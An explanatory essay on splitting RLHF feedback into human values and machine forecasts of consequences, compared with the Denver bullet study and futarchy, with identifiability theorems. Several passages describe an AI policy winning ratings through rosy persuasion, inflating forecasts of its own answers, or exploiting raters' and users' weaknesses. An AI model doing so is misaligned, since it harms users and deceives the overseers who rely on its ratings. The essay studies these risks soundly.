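# Splitting AI training feedback into human value judgements and machine forecasts of consequences

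## Why one rating mixes a forecast with a value judgement

Companies train AI assistants partly on human opinion. People compare an assistant's answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is still a standard stage in training language models, the systems behind these assistants.

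A person who rates a piece of advice guesses what will happen if someone follows it and judges how good or bad that would be. The training data contain only the resulting rating. Some proposals would have a forecaster, which could be an AI model or a betting market, predict the consequences, and have people rate those consequences instead of the advice. The idea has a political precedent in futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposed form of government, in which citizens would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs".

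### How training from human feedback works

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks for which nobody could easily write a scoring formula. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. About 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Because nobody could watch all the practice this takes, the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict the person's choices and used its predictions in their place.

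At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to the language model GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
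3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts with no human looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

The model being trained in step 3 is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing answers. About 40 contractors served as raters and supplied the human judgement.

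A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the raters' choices to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Christiano's team compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Equal scores mean that raters choose each answer half the time. A gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) expresses this as minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). The formula uses only the gaps between scores,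 so adding ten points to every score does not affect the result. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the score as a proxy inferred from comparisons, not as an absolute measure of utility.

Raters often disagree. In OpenAI's project, two raters gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random variation around a single underlying score, so it cannot distinguish disagreement about the facts from disagreement about what matters.

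Developers now often use another AI model in place of the human rater. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent, though he adds that AI feedback has not fully displaced human data. An AI judge that picks the better of two pieces of advice still has to guess at their consequences and weigh them, so its rating also mixes a forecast with a value judgement.

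### What a rating of advice contains

OpenAI had trouble early on with the forecasting that rating can require. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group, which a rater can mostly settle by reading the answer. But their list still included an item for harmful advice, and it is hard to judge whether advice is harmful without some idea of what happens to the people who take it.

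The two jobs can be written as one sum. Let a be an answer or action, and let o be an outcome, meaning what happens in the world afterwards over some stated period. The rater holds some probability for each outcome, p_rater(o | a), and puts some value on it, u(o). Then

rater's approval of a = Σ p_rater(o | a) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o

The proposed replacement keeps the values and changes the source of the probabilities:

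split approval of a = Σ p_forecaster(o | a) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o

In practice, developers would get u(o) from an outcome value model, which is trained on people's ratings of described outcomes, not of answers. The formula is an idealisation of what a considered verdict would have to take into account, and real raters do not do this arithmetic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define almost the same pair of quantities in *RLHS*. Their "foresight value" is the utility a person expects, given their own beliefs after talking to the AI. Their "hindsight value" is the utility expected under the AI's model of the world. Beyond ordinary human error, they prefer hindsight value because the rater reads the answer before forming the forecast, so the answer can influence the forecast. A rosy answer raises p_rater for the good outcomes without making them more likely. Training then rewards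 rosy answers, so immediate ratings can rise while users do worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a rating can depend on the probabilities. Someone who has taken a sleeping pill every night for a year asks an assistant how to come off it. One answer is to stop at once and the other is to taper the dose. Over the next three months the person will sleep well without the pill, go back to taking it, or suffer harm from withdrawal.

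| Whose probabilities, and which advice | Good sleep (value 1) | Relapse (value 0.4) | Withdrawal harm (value 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater, stop at once | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Rater, taper | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Forecaster, stop at once | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Forecaster, taper | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The rater prefers stopping to tapering, by 0.80 to 0.68. With the forecaster's probabilities and the same values, tapering scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.42. Most of the reversal comes from the chance of withdrawal harm after an abrupt stop, which the rater puts at 5% and the forecaster at 40%.

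Hiring more raters does not help if they share the mistake. Suppose the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula are ten times the expected values in the table. Raters like this one would then choose stopping in about 77% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of that figure more precise, and the policy would still learn to recommend stopping.

A learning system can also misread the rating if it is given the drug's true risks and assumes that the rater knows them too. Under the forecaster's probabilities, stopping is the better choice only for someone who values withdrawal harm above 0.91, nearly as highly as sleeping well. The system would therefore infer that the rater hardly minds withdrawal, when in fact the rater was mistaken about the drug's risks.

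*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this error with a robot on a grid. A person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers the clip in which the robot heads left. A system that knows the grid has edges, and assumes the person knows this too, infers that the person wants something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to estimate a person's goals and expectations together, and they prove that, under two axioms, this can recover the goals even when the expectations are wrong.

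### Evidence that raters forecast

In the original experiments, Christiano and colleagues noticed that people rating play in Enduro, an Atari racing game, tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. Their ratings included what they expected to happen next. This helped, and the resulting system outperformed a standard algorithm that learned from the game's real score. Mixing forecasts into ratings does no harm when the raters forecast well, and most people can predict where a car on a screen will go.

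Christiano's team nonetheless assumed that raters add up only the value of what a clip shows. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people instead judge how far a choice falls short of the best one available, including what they expect to happen afterwards. They extend the argument to chatbots such as ChatGPT, where they think a reward model's score is better understood as an estimate of an answer's long-run advantage than as a reward for the answer alone. If they are right, an ordinary reward model already contains the raters' forecast, and nobody can separate it out to inspect or correct it.

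The most direct test comes from Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), who asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if executed badly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The group that had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). Everyone's clips came from the same pool, so the difference presumably lay in what people expected the car to do.

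The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the beliefs were about a car's competence, which is quite different from the effects of medical advice. Still, the study shows that a change in belief alone can change a preference rating. In a companion simulation, an agent that never slipped earned an average return of 7.92 in a small grid world when its simulated ratings were based on the correct assumption that it never slipped, and 3.49 when they were based on the assumption that it moved at random a tenth of the time. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but not in every condition.

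### Three assumptions behind the split

Swapping p_forecaster for p_rater is an improvement only if three things are true.

The first assumption is that someone can describe outcomes neutrally. Raters cannot value an outcome from a label such as "relapse" alone, so they need a description of what it involves. "Back on the pill after a failed attempt" and "sleeping as before, with the pill" could both describe the same three months. People may well value the two descriptions differently, so whoever writes them influences the values raters give.

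The split also assumes that people can value an outcome without forecasting. A rater who gives relapse 0.4 may be imagining a second attempt next spring, or a lifetime on the pill. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a chess player whose only goal is to win, but who still favours a position in which they have captured the queen because they expect it to lead to a win. Every description of an outcome stops at some date, and the rater's guesses about what happens afterwards can affect the rating. Describing a longer period reduces this problem but makes the forecaster's task harder.

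The third assumption is that the forecaster is accurate and honest. If the forecaster in the example put withdrawal harm after an abrupt stop at 7% instead of 40%, and moved the difference to good sleep, stopping would again score higher, by 0.75 to 0.74. Raters who saw only the outcomes could not object to the changed forecast. Honesty is a separate concern because developers might use the policy itself as the forecaster, and a policy scores higher when it predicts good results for its own answers. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the forecasting model's input, so that it predicts the result of the user's decision without information about how the assistant persuaded them. The forecasts may still be wrong, but the assistant cannot raise its score by choosing words that distort them.

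### Where the split matters

Splitting the feedback makes more difference the further the rater's probabilities are from the truth, and some questions hardly involve probabilities at all. Anyone with a calculator can check the answer to 17 × 24, for example. In mathematics and programming, developers often have a program check the answer instead of a rater, for example against a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. They must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, but that value judgement involves little forecasting. Much of what ordinary RLHF teaches also requires little forecasting. Lambert sees its main contribution in style and other subtle preferences, and readers know straight away whether a tone suits them.

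The consequences of advice, plans and public policy arrive long after the rating, depend on what other people do, and often take expertise to predict that the rater lacks. One sample prompt that Ouyang and colleagues published asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and a rater can judge the result by reading it. Another asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. To rank two answers to that prompt, a rater has to guess what would happen to a stranger who tried them. To rank answers on whether a city should cap its rents, the rater has to guess the effects on thousands of landlords and tenants over many years.

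## Two earlier designs: the Denver bullet study and futarchy

Long before RLHF, people tried taking the facts from one group and the values from another. "Science, Values, and Human Judgment", a 1976 paper in *Science* by the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, describes how they did this to settle a dispute over police ammunition. Twenty years later, Robin Hanson proposed that betting markets should supply the facts, and he went on to design a form of government around the idea.

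### The Denver bullet study

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace the round-nosed bullets in their handguns, which they said often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. He claimed that it flattened on impact and so stopped people more reliably, penetrated less and was less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries. A draft bill, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them.

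According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, the city then held hearings, and both sides called on ballistics experts. Everyone argued about which bullet to buy, so each argument combined a claim about what a bullet does to a body with a view of what a police bullet ought to do. Hammond and Adelman thought that the politicians had ended up judging ballistics, which they weren't qualified to do, while the ballistics experts were doing the politicians' job badly.

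They divided the work. From the city's policy makers they learned which properties of a bullet mattered: how well it stops an attacker, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on these properties. Written as a weighted sum, the combined score of a bullet b is

score(b) = w₁ × stopping(b) + w₂ × safety from serious injury(b) + w₃ × safety of bystanders(b)

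Hammond and Adelman gave the three properties equal weight. The highest-scoring bullet, they wrote, "has greater stopping effectiveness and is less apt to cause injury" than the standard bullet, and it also threatened bystanders less. Stopping power depends on the width of the entry wound, while danger to bystanders depends on penetration, so a bullet can improve on one without getting worse on the other. The police department and the city council accepted the recommendation, and the new bullet went into service.

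In an invented example, the experts give bullet X 0.9 for stopping, 0.3 for safety from injury and 0.4 for bystanders, and give bullet Y 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 on the same measures. With equal weights, the formula gives Y the higher score, 0.63 to 0.53. Someone who puts 80% of the weight on stopping and 10% on each of the others would choose X, by 0.79 to 0.61. The two sides can then see that they disagree about the weights, and that more evidence from ballistics experts will not settle the matter.

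Choosing equal weights is a value judgement, even though it looks neutral. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Giving each a third of the weight therefore gives about two-thirds to what is nearly a single property. If the list had instead split stopping power under two headings, equal weights would have favoured the police chief's side of the argument.

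The Denver case shows that the method is workable and that officials can accept its answer. It doesn't establish whether Denver got a better bullet than further hearings would have produced, because there was no comparison. Only the police and the council are recorded as accepting the result, and the groups that had objected may have felt differently. The factual questions were also fairly easy, because specialists can measure penetration and wound width before a city buys the bullets, and it is reasonably clear who those specialists are.

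Adelman later generalised from the case, arguing that policy makers should make the value judgements, technical experts should make the factual ones, including forecasts, and analysts should combine the two with an explicit method. For many public decisions, though, the relevant facts lie years ahead, and people disagree about whose predictions to trust.

### How futarchy works

In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson doubts that governments can solve this problem by appointing a panel. He argues that experts placed in charge might serve their own interests, and would soon stop being the people who know most. A betting market does not need to identify the experts in advance. Anyone may bet, but people who know little have a reason to stay out, and those who wrongly think they know a lot lose their money.

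Hanson (2026) recalls in *My Best Idea* that he first posted the idea on April 25, 1996. The fullest account is *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007), which discusses 33 objections. The argument assumes that democracies fail largely because they do not gather available information, that markets are the best institution known for gathering it, and that people can tell after the fact whether a nation has done well. To support the assumption about markets, he cites comparisons with rival forecasts. Betting markets were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons for US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight.

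The procedure has five steps:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee the agencies that calculate it afterwards. Hanson calls it GDP+. A very simple version averages the square root of GDP over all future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the one before. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness.
2. Someone puts forward a proposal, perhaps for a fee.
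3. Traders bet on the welfare measure in two markets. Bets in one count only if the proposal passes, and bets in the other only if it fails.
4. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law.
5. The exchange cancels every bet on the option not taken and returns the money. The other bets pay out once the agencies have published the welfare figure.

Suppose the agencies rate welfare from 0 to 1, a contract pays that number in dollars, and the proposal is to cut tariffs. Contracts trade at $0.62 in the market conditional on the cut and $0.60 in the market conditional on no change. A trader who expects welfare of 0.66 after a cut buys 1,000 contracts in the first market for $620.

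| What happens | The trader receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs are cut, and welfare turns out at 0.66 | $660 | $40 |
| Tariffs are cut, and welfare turns out at 0.55 | $550 | −$70 |
| Tariffs are not cut | $620 (refund) | $0 |

Her expected profit per contract is

P(cut) × (E[welfare | cut] − price)

where E[welfare | cut] is the welfare she expects given that the cut goes ahead. If she thinks the cut has an even chance of passing, her 1,000 contracts are worth an expected $20. The chance of passing affects how much she can make, but not whether buying is worthwhile. Traders who think like her therefore keep buying until the price reaches the welfare they expect after a cut. Each of the two prices is in this way a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if the country takes a particular action.

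Hanson leaves the meaning of "clearly higher" to the constitution and suggests starting with cautious rules. The gap between the two markets' prices might have to be at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. A proposer might pay $100,000 and get back ten times that if the proposal passes.

### Protection against a badly defined welfare measure

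Traders in this system have no reason to care whether the welfare measure is good. Hanson accepts that they would favour whatever raises measured welfare, including proposals that only widen the gap between measured and real welfare. He sees this as a familiar problem that companies handle tolerably well when they set a salesperson's bonus.

His main safeguard is a second market that can veto proposals. Its traders bet on welfare as the country will define it later, for example in a year. Suppose today's measure counts income but not the state of rivers, and a factory owner proposes lifting the limits on discharging waste. Traders in the ordinary markets expect welfare to be 0.64 if the proposal passes and 0.60 if it doesn't. But traders in the veto market expect representatives to see the dead fish and add water quality to the measure. They therefore expect welfare to be 0.56 with the proposal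 and 0.60 without it, so it does not become law. Anyone who notices that the measure omits something important can make money by betting that representatives will add it.

Hanson concedes that this favours representatives with private knowledge of coming changes to the definition. The veto also works only for faults that representatives will recognise and correct within the year, so a proposal whose damage takes a decade to become visible would pass both markets.

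He adds some legal limits. Markets may not approve proposals that substantially change how the agencies measure welfare. Courts would also strike down definitions of welfare that are written to favor a particular decision, such as one that adds a large bonus to the welfare figure if the government builds a certain road. Without that rule, representatives could go back to choosing actions directly, because traders would have to agree that building the road raises welfare.

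### Correlation and causation

A deeper objection is that the prices can measure the wrong quantity. A trader in the first market estimates how well the country will do *given that* the proposal passes. The public wants to know how well the country would do *because* it passed. Statisticians write the first quantity as E[W | N] and the second as E[W | do(N)], where W is welfare and N the new proposal. The two differ whenever the proposal's passing is evidence about something else that affects welfare.

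In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates this with a company whose chair may or may not have a grudge against the chief executive. Suppose firing the chief executive would add $10 to the share price in either case, but a chair with a grudge will also damage the company in other ways.

| Situation | Chance | Chance that the chair fires | Share price if fired | Share price if kept |
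|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grudge | 80% | 10% | $210 | $200 |
| Grudge | 20% | 90% | $150 | $140 |

Averaged over the two situations, firing the executive would lead to a share price of $198 and keeping them would lead to $188. But traders who do not know about the grudge would pay only about $168 in the market that assumes firing and about $198 in the one that assumes keeping, because 69% of the cases in which the chair fires involve a grudge. A board that followed these prices would keep an executive it should replace.

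Medical researchers have the same trouble with observational data. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Dynomight made this comparison in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), and credits Anders_H's 2015 essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* with the first fully general statement of the problem.

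Hanson's 2007 paper discusses a version of this problem, in which a board knows more than the traders do, and offers two remedies. Insiders can trade, so that prices include what they know, or the decision can be determined directly by the prices instead of by someone who consults them. In both cases the decision should fall within a short, announced period. The second remedy solves the problem of the chair with a grudge, because a chair with no say in the decision cannot reveal anything through it.

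Dynomight replies with an example of two coins to show that handing control to the market is not enough. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that the side is heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But a trader who expects the market to learn which side B lands on before trading ends should pay more for B. If the side is heads, B's price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If the side is tails, B's price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

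Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market, in which the organiser revealed B's nature a day before the close. Traders bid B far above A beforehand, as predicted. Once they knew the truth the prices were right, and so the final decision was sound. Dynomight then changed the set-up so that the bias could last until the decision. Every day the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals B's nature. Let U be the price of B before either happens. If traders expect the organiser to flip B should the market close first, they break even when

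½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

which gives U ≈ 0.74. The market would therefore flip B in preference to A if it closed that day. With these coins the mistake costs only one percentage point, but it can cost more. By the same calculation, a trick coin with just a 45% chance of being heads would trade at 62 cents and beat the 60% coin.

Dynomight proves that changing the payouts does not help. The proof covers any payout based on what the trader paid, the final price and the result, as long as bets are cancelled when the final price is too low. If two traders agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases, they should pay the same for a contract. Their overall estimates differ, so that price cannot reveal both.

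A commenter on the essay answered that futarchy needs only to pick the best option, and that the distortion fades for options which are likely to win. In the commenter's example, a market on cancer treatments includes the option of cutting off the patient's left leg. Traders may overpay for it while it looks unlikely, because they will almost certainly get a refund. If it came close to winning, those who thought it useless would sell. This is a good reason not to worry about distorted prices for options with little chance of winning, but it does not fix the second coin market, where B is the favourite and traders still overpay because they may learn the truth in time to avoid the loss.

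Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set the price but before the decision is made, and he advises avoiding that order of events. When the decision date is uncertain, he would hold a new market just before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. A trader who buys coin B in today's market can then no longer count on tomorrow's news, because tomorrow's decision has its own market.

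Both writers also mention deciding some cases by lottery. Suppose the company in the table committed to deciding a small share of cases by coin toss and counted bets only in those cases. Firing would no longer be evidence of a grudge, and the two prices would settle at their correct values of $198 and $188. But the company would sometimes have to knowingly take the worse option, and traders would have less reason to do research because their money would be tied up in bets that rarely count.

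Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than their two titles suggest. If the decision depends only on what traders already know when they set the price, they learn nothing new from the decision, and the conditional price can be read as a causal one. Hanson thinks that institutions can usually arrange this. Dynomight thinks the arrangements are burdensome and that enthusiasts tend to leave them out, and would treat ordinary conditional prices as more observational evidence.

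### Trials

Hanson's 2007 paper recommends testing futarchy first in laboratory experiments, then in companies, then in a body such as a central bank. Monetary policy suits the method because people largely agree on the results they want, such as steady growth and low inflation, and argue mostly about how to get them.

Early attempts were advisory or never launched. From 1996, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for election betting, could be combined to estimate each party's vote against different opposing nominees. In that year's prices, at least one other Republican always had a higher expected vote against Bill Clinton than Bob Dole, the actual nominee. The Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design, would have estimated how trends in the Middle East depended on American decisions. The government cancelled it in July 2003 after critics labelled it "Terrorism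 Futures".

Most later interest in futarchy has come from blockchain organisations, whose members hold digital tokens and vote on how to spend shared funds. The Ethereum Blog (2014) introduced the idea to this audience. These organisations can use the price of their own token instead of defining a welfare measure, which is the hardest part of Hanson's design. Traders exchange the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and the proposal goes through if the token is worth more in the "pass" market. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, is the best-known organisation governed this way.

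Futarchy's design is not settled. A conference talk, *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy* (kas.eth and Hanson, 2024), listed open problems that included getting people to participate and aligning a project's founders with its investors. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that such systems still need human reviewers, which conflicts with the aims of organisations that want to run without anyone in charge.

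In April 2026, Hanson wrote that trials had begun only in the last few years, and that organisations had been reluctant because their decision making is "usually quite political". He gave no figures on how the decisions had turned out. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because bets on rejected options never settle and nobody learns what those options would have done. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* raises a related doubt about the evidence from elections and printer sales. Those markets predicted events that they did not influence, so their accuracy may not carry over to markets whose prices decide what happens.

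### From futarchy to reward modelling

The Denver study and futarchy both separate value judgements from factual ones, as does the proposed split in AI training feedback. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a system that aggregates both values and information. He would replace the information part and keep the value part. The proposed split treats a rater's verdict the same way, keeping the rater's value judgement and replacing the rater's prediction of consequences with a machine forecast.

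| Part of the design | Denver | Futarchy | Split feedback for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting consequences | Ballistics experts | Traders | Forecaster |
| Defining a good result | Properties chosen with the city's policy makers, equally weighted | Welfare measure set by elected representatives | Outcome value model trained on people's ratings of outcomes |
| Turning both into a decision | The bullet with the highest score wins | The proposal passes if its price is clearly higher | Training makes the policy more likely to give answers with a high expected value |

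Hanson proposed futarchy for companies, agencies and nations, and the right-hand column extends his design to a different problem. Liang and colleagues' hindsight value method comes closest to this extension. It carries over only part of Hanson's design, because it uses no market and the person giving feedback judges the assistant in light of the forecast results.

The difference in the last row is larger than it looks. Futarchy decides one proposal at a time, and its markets can approve the reversal of a bad law once traders recognise the mistake. A training update changes how the model answers many questions that no forecaster considered, so an error in the values or the forecasts spreads much further. Hanson's veto would therefore be more useful here. A developer could predict how people will rate the same outcomes a year later, after more experience of them, and hold back any answer that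 does well on today's ratings but badly on the predicted ones.

The problem of correlation also carries over, though training makes part of it easy to avoid. A policy picks its answers partly at random and has no information about the user beyond the conversation. If it tells some users to stop their sleeping pills at once and others with the same question to taper, the two groups should be alike on average, so differences in what happens to them are effects of the advice. Training therefore already includes the lottery that futarchy would have to add, but someone still has to find out what happened to the users.

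Forecasters that learn from ordinary records do not have this advantage. Suppose doctors recommend tapering mainly to their heaviest users. Patients who taper will then suffer more withdrawal than patients who stop at once, even if tapering helps everyone. A forecaster that reproduced this pattern would be accurate about the patients in the records but would still steer the policy towards telling people to stop abruptly. The same can happen if the forecaster is given only the user's decision, because people who choose to stop at once may differ from those who choose to taper. Developers who want forecasts to guide advice therefore have to ask for predictions of the advice's effect, and check them against cases where people were randomly assigned different answers.

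## Why beliefs and values must be collected separately

No statistical method can work out raters' values from ordinary ratings without further assumptions, because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce exactly the same ratings. If one could, developers could analyse the large collections of ratings they already hold instead of paying people to rate outcomes.

### Identical ratings from different beliefs and values

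Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job and open a café, which will either succeed or fail within three years. Two raters both value success at 1 and staying in the job at 0.6, but they disagree about how likely success is and how bad failure would be.

| | Chance of success | Value of failure | Approval of leaving | Approval of leaving if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
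| First rater | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second rater | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In ordinary feedback, both raters prefer leaving to staying by the same margin, 0.70 to 0.60. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of success at 30%. The person should then stay according to the first rater's values, but still leave according to the second's. A developer who has only the ratings does not know which values to combine with the forecast.

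Many other raters would fit as well. For any chance of success p up to 0.7, a rater who gives failure a value of (0.7 − p)/(1 − p) rates leaving at 0.70. Collecting ratings of more business plans does not solve the problem, because each plan adds both a rating and an unknown, the rater's chance of success for that plan. Ten plans give ten ratings but eleven unknowns, counting the value the rater gives failure. The ratings do set some limits. For instance, someone who rates one of the plans at 0.1 cannot value failure above 0.1. But every value of failure within those limits fits the ratings equally well when paired with the right chances of success.

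Attention causes a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice between two answers as

log-odds of choosing the first answer = default + attention × difference in value

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If the default is zero, a large difference of 2 that raters barely notice (attention 0.1) gives the same result as a small difference of 0.2 that they notice fully (attention 1). In both cases they choose the better answer 55% of the time. A near-even vote may therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious fault which is hard to see. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the three ingredients, whatever model the developer fits and however much data there is.

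### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The difficulty extends to inferring what people want from any behaviour, not just ratings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function measures how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner turns that reward function into behaviour, and it includes the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses.

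Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. To prove this, choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour. Even a complete record of what someone does therefore rules out no reward function. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, one of a family of results showing that learning methods cannot succeed without assumptions. Whatever course an AI takes, there is also a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the AI's shortfall from the best course is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

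The usual way round such theorems is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
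- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour already contains it, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. A realistic explanation has to contain much more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine.

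A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour also has a reversed version that is nearly as short. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what the person wants, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Simplicity is therefore not enough to determine whether a rater who recommends tapering off sleeping pills wants patients to recover, or wants them to suffer and is bad at making that happen.

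Program length depends on the programming language, so the proofs cover only languages in which a few basic operations take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are. The mirror-image result does not depend on that conjecture.

People nonetheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Most such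 assumptions are so obvious that nobody thinks to state them, which makes a complete list very hard to write.

The theorem still applies when feedback is split, because rating a described outcome is also behaviour. A developer who uses these ratings assumes that people who say they would hate an outcome really would. But this is a weaker assumption than ordinary ratings require. To infer values from a rating of medical advice, a developer also has to assume something about what the rater believes the drug will do.

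Gorman and Armstrong also prefer learning values directly, because they think it is dangerous for an AI to know people's weaknesses. They simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day to users with five preferences and five weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. When the system knew both and chose videos to maximize the chance that users would finish them, users finished about 77% and were worse off than if they had done something else. When it chose the video each user would value most, users finished about 46% and were better off. The simulation's scoring gave users no benefit from having their weaknesses exploited, which built in the direction of the result. The concern still applies to RLHF, since a policy could use a detailed model of raters' mistakes to get high ratings for bad answers.

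### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists had the same problem when they tried to measure beliefs through bets. Suppose a football fan will pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if her team loses, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it wins. She may think the team has a 40% chance of losing. Or she may put the chance at 25% and value a dollar twice as much after a loss, when she needs cheering up. The two tickets are then worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 to her, the same ratio as 40 to 60.

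Leonard Savage's classic theory of 1954 derives a unique set of probabilities from a person's choices, but only by treating each prize as equally valuable in every state of the world. Without that assumption the person has a state-dependent utility u(x, s), the value of prize x in state s. Anyone can then replace her probabilities p(s) with other probabilities q(s), provided that they rule out the same states, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

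p(s) × u(x, s) = q(s) × [u(x, s) × p(s)/q(s)]

Every product stays the same, so every choice does too.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, show that it can be unclear even which prizes have a constant value. In their example, a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, and a person will pay the same price for each of three tickets, one for each rate, that pay $1 if that rate occurs. If dollars have the same value to the person at every rate, each rate has a probability of one third. If yen do, the same choices imply probabilities of about 41%, 32% and 27%. Dollars and yen cannot both keep a constant value when the rate between them changes, and we cannot tell from the person's choices which of them does.

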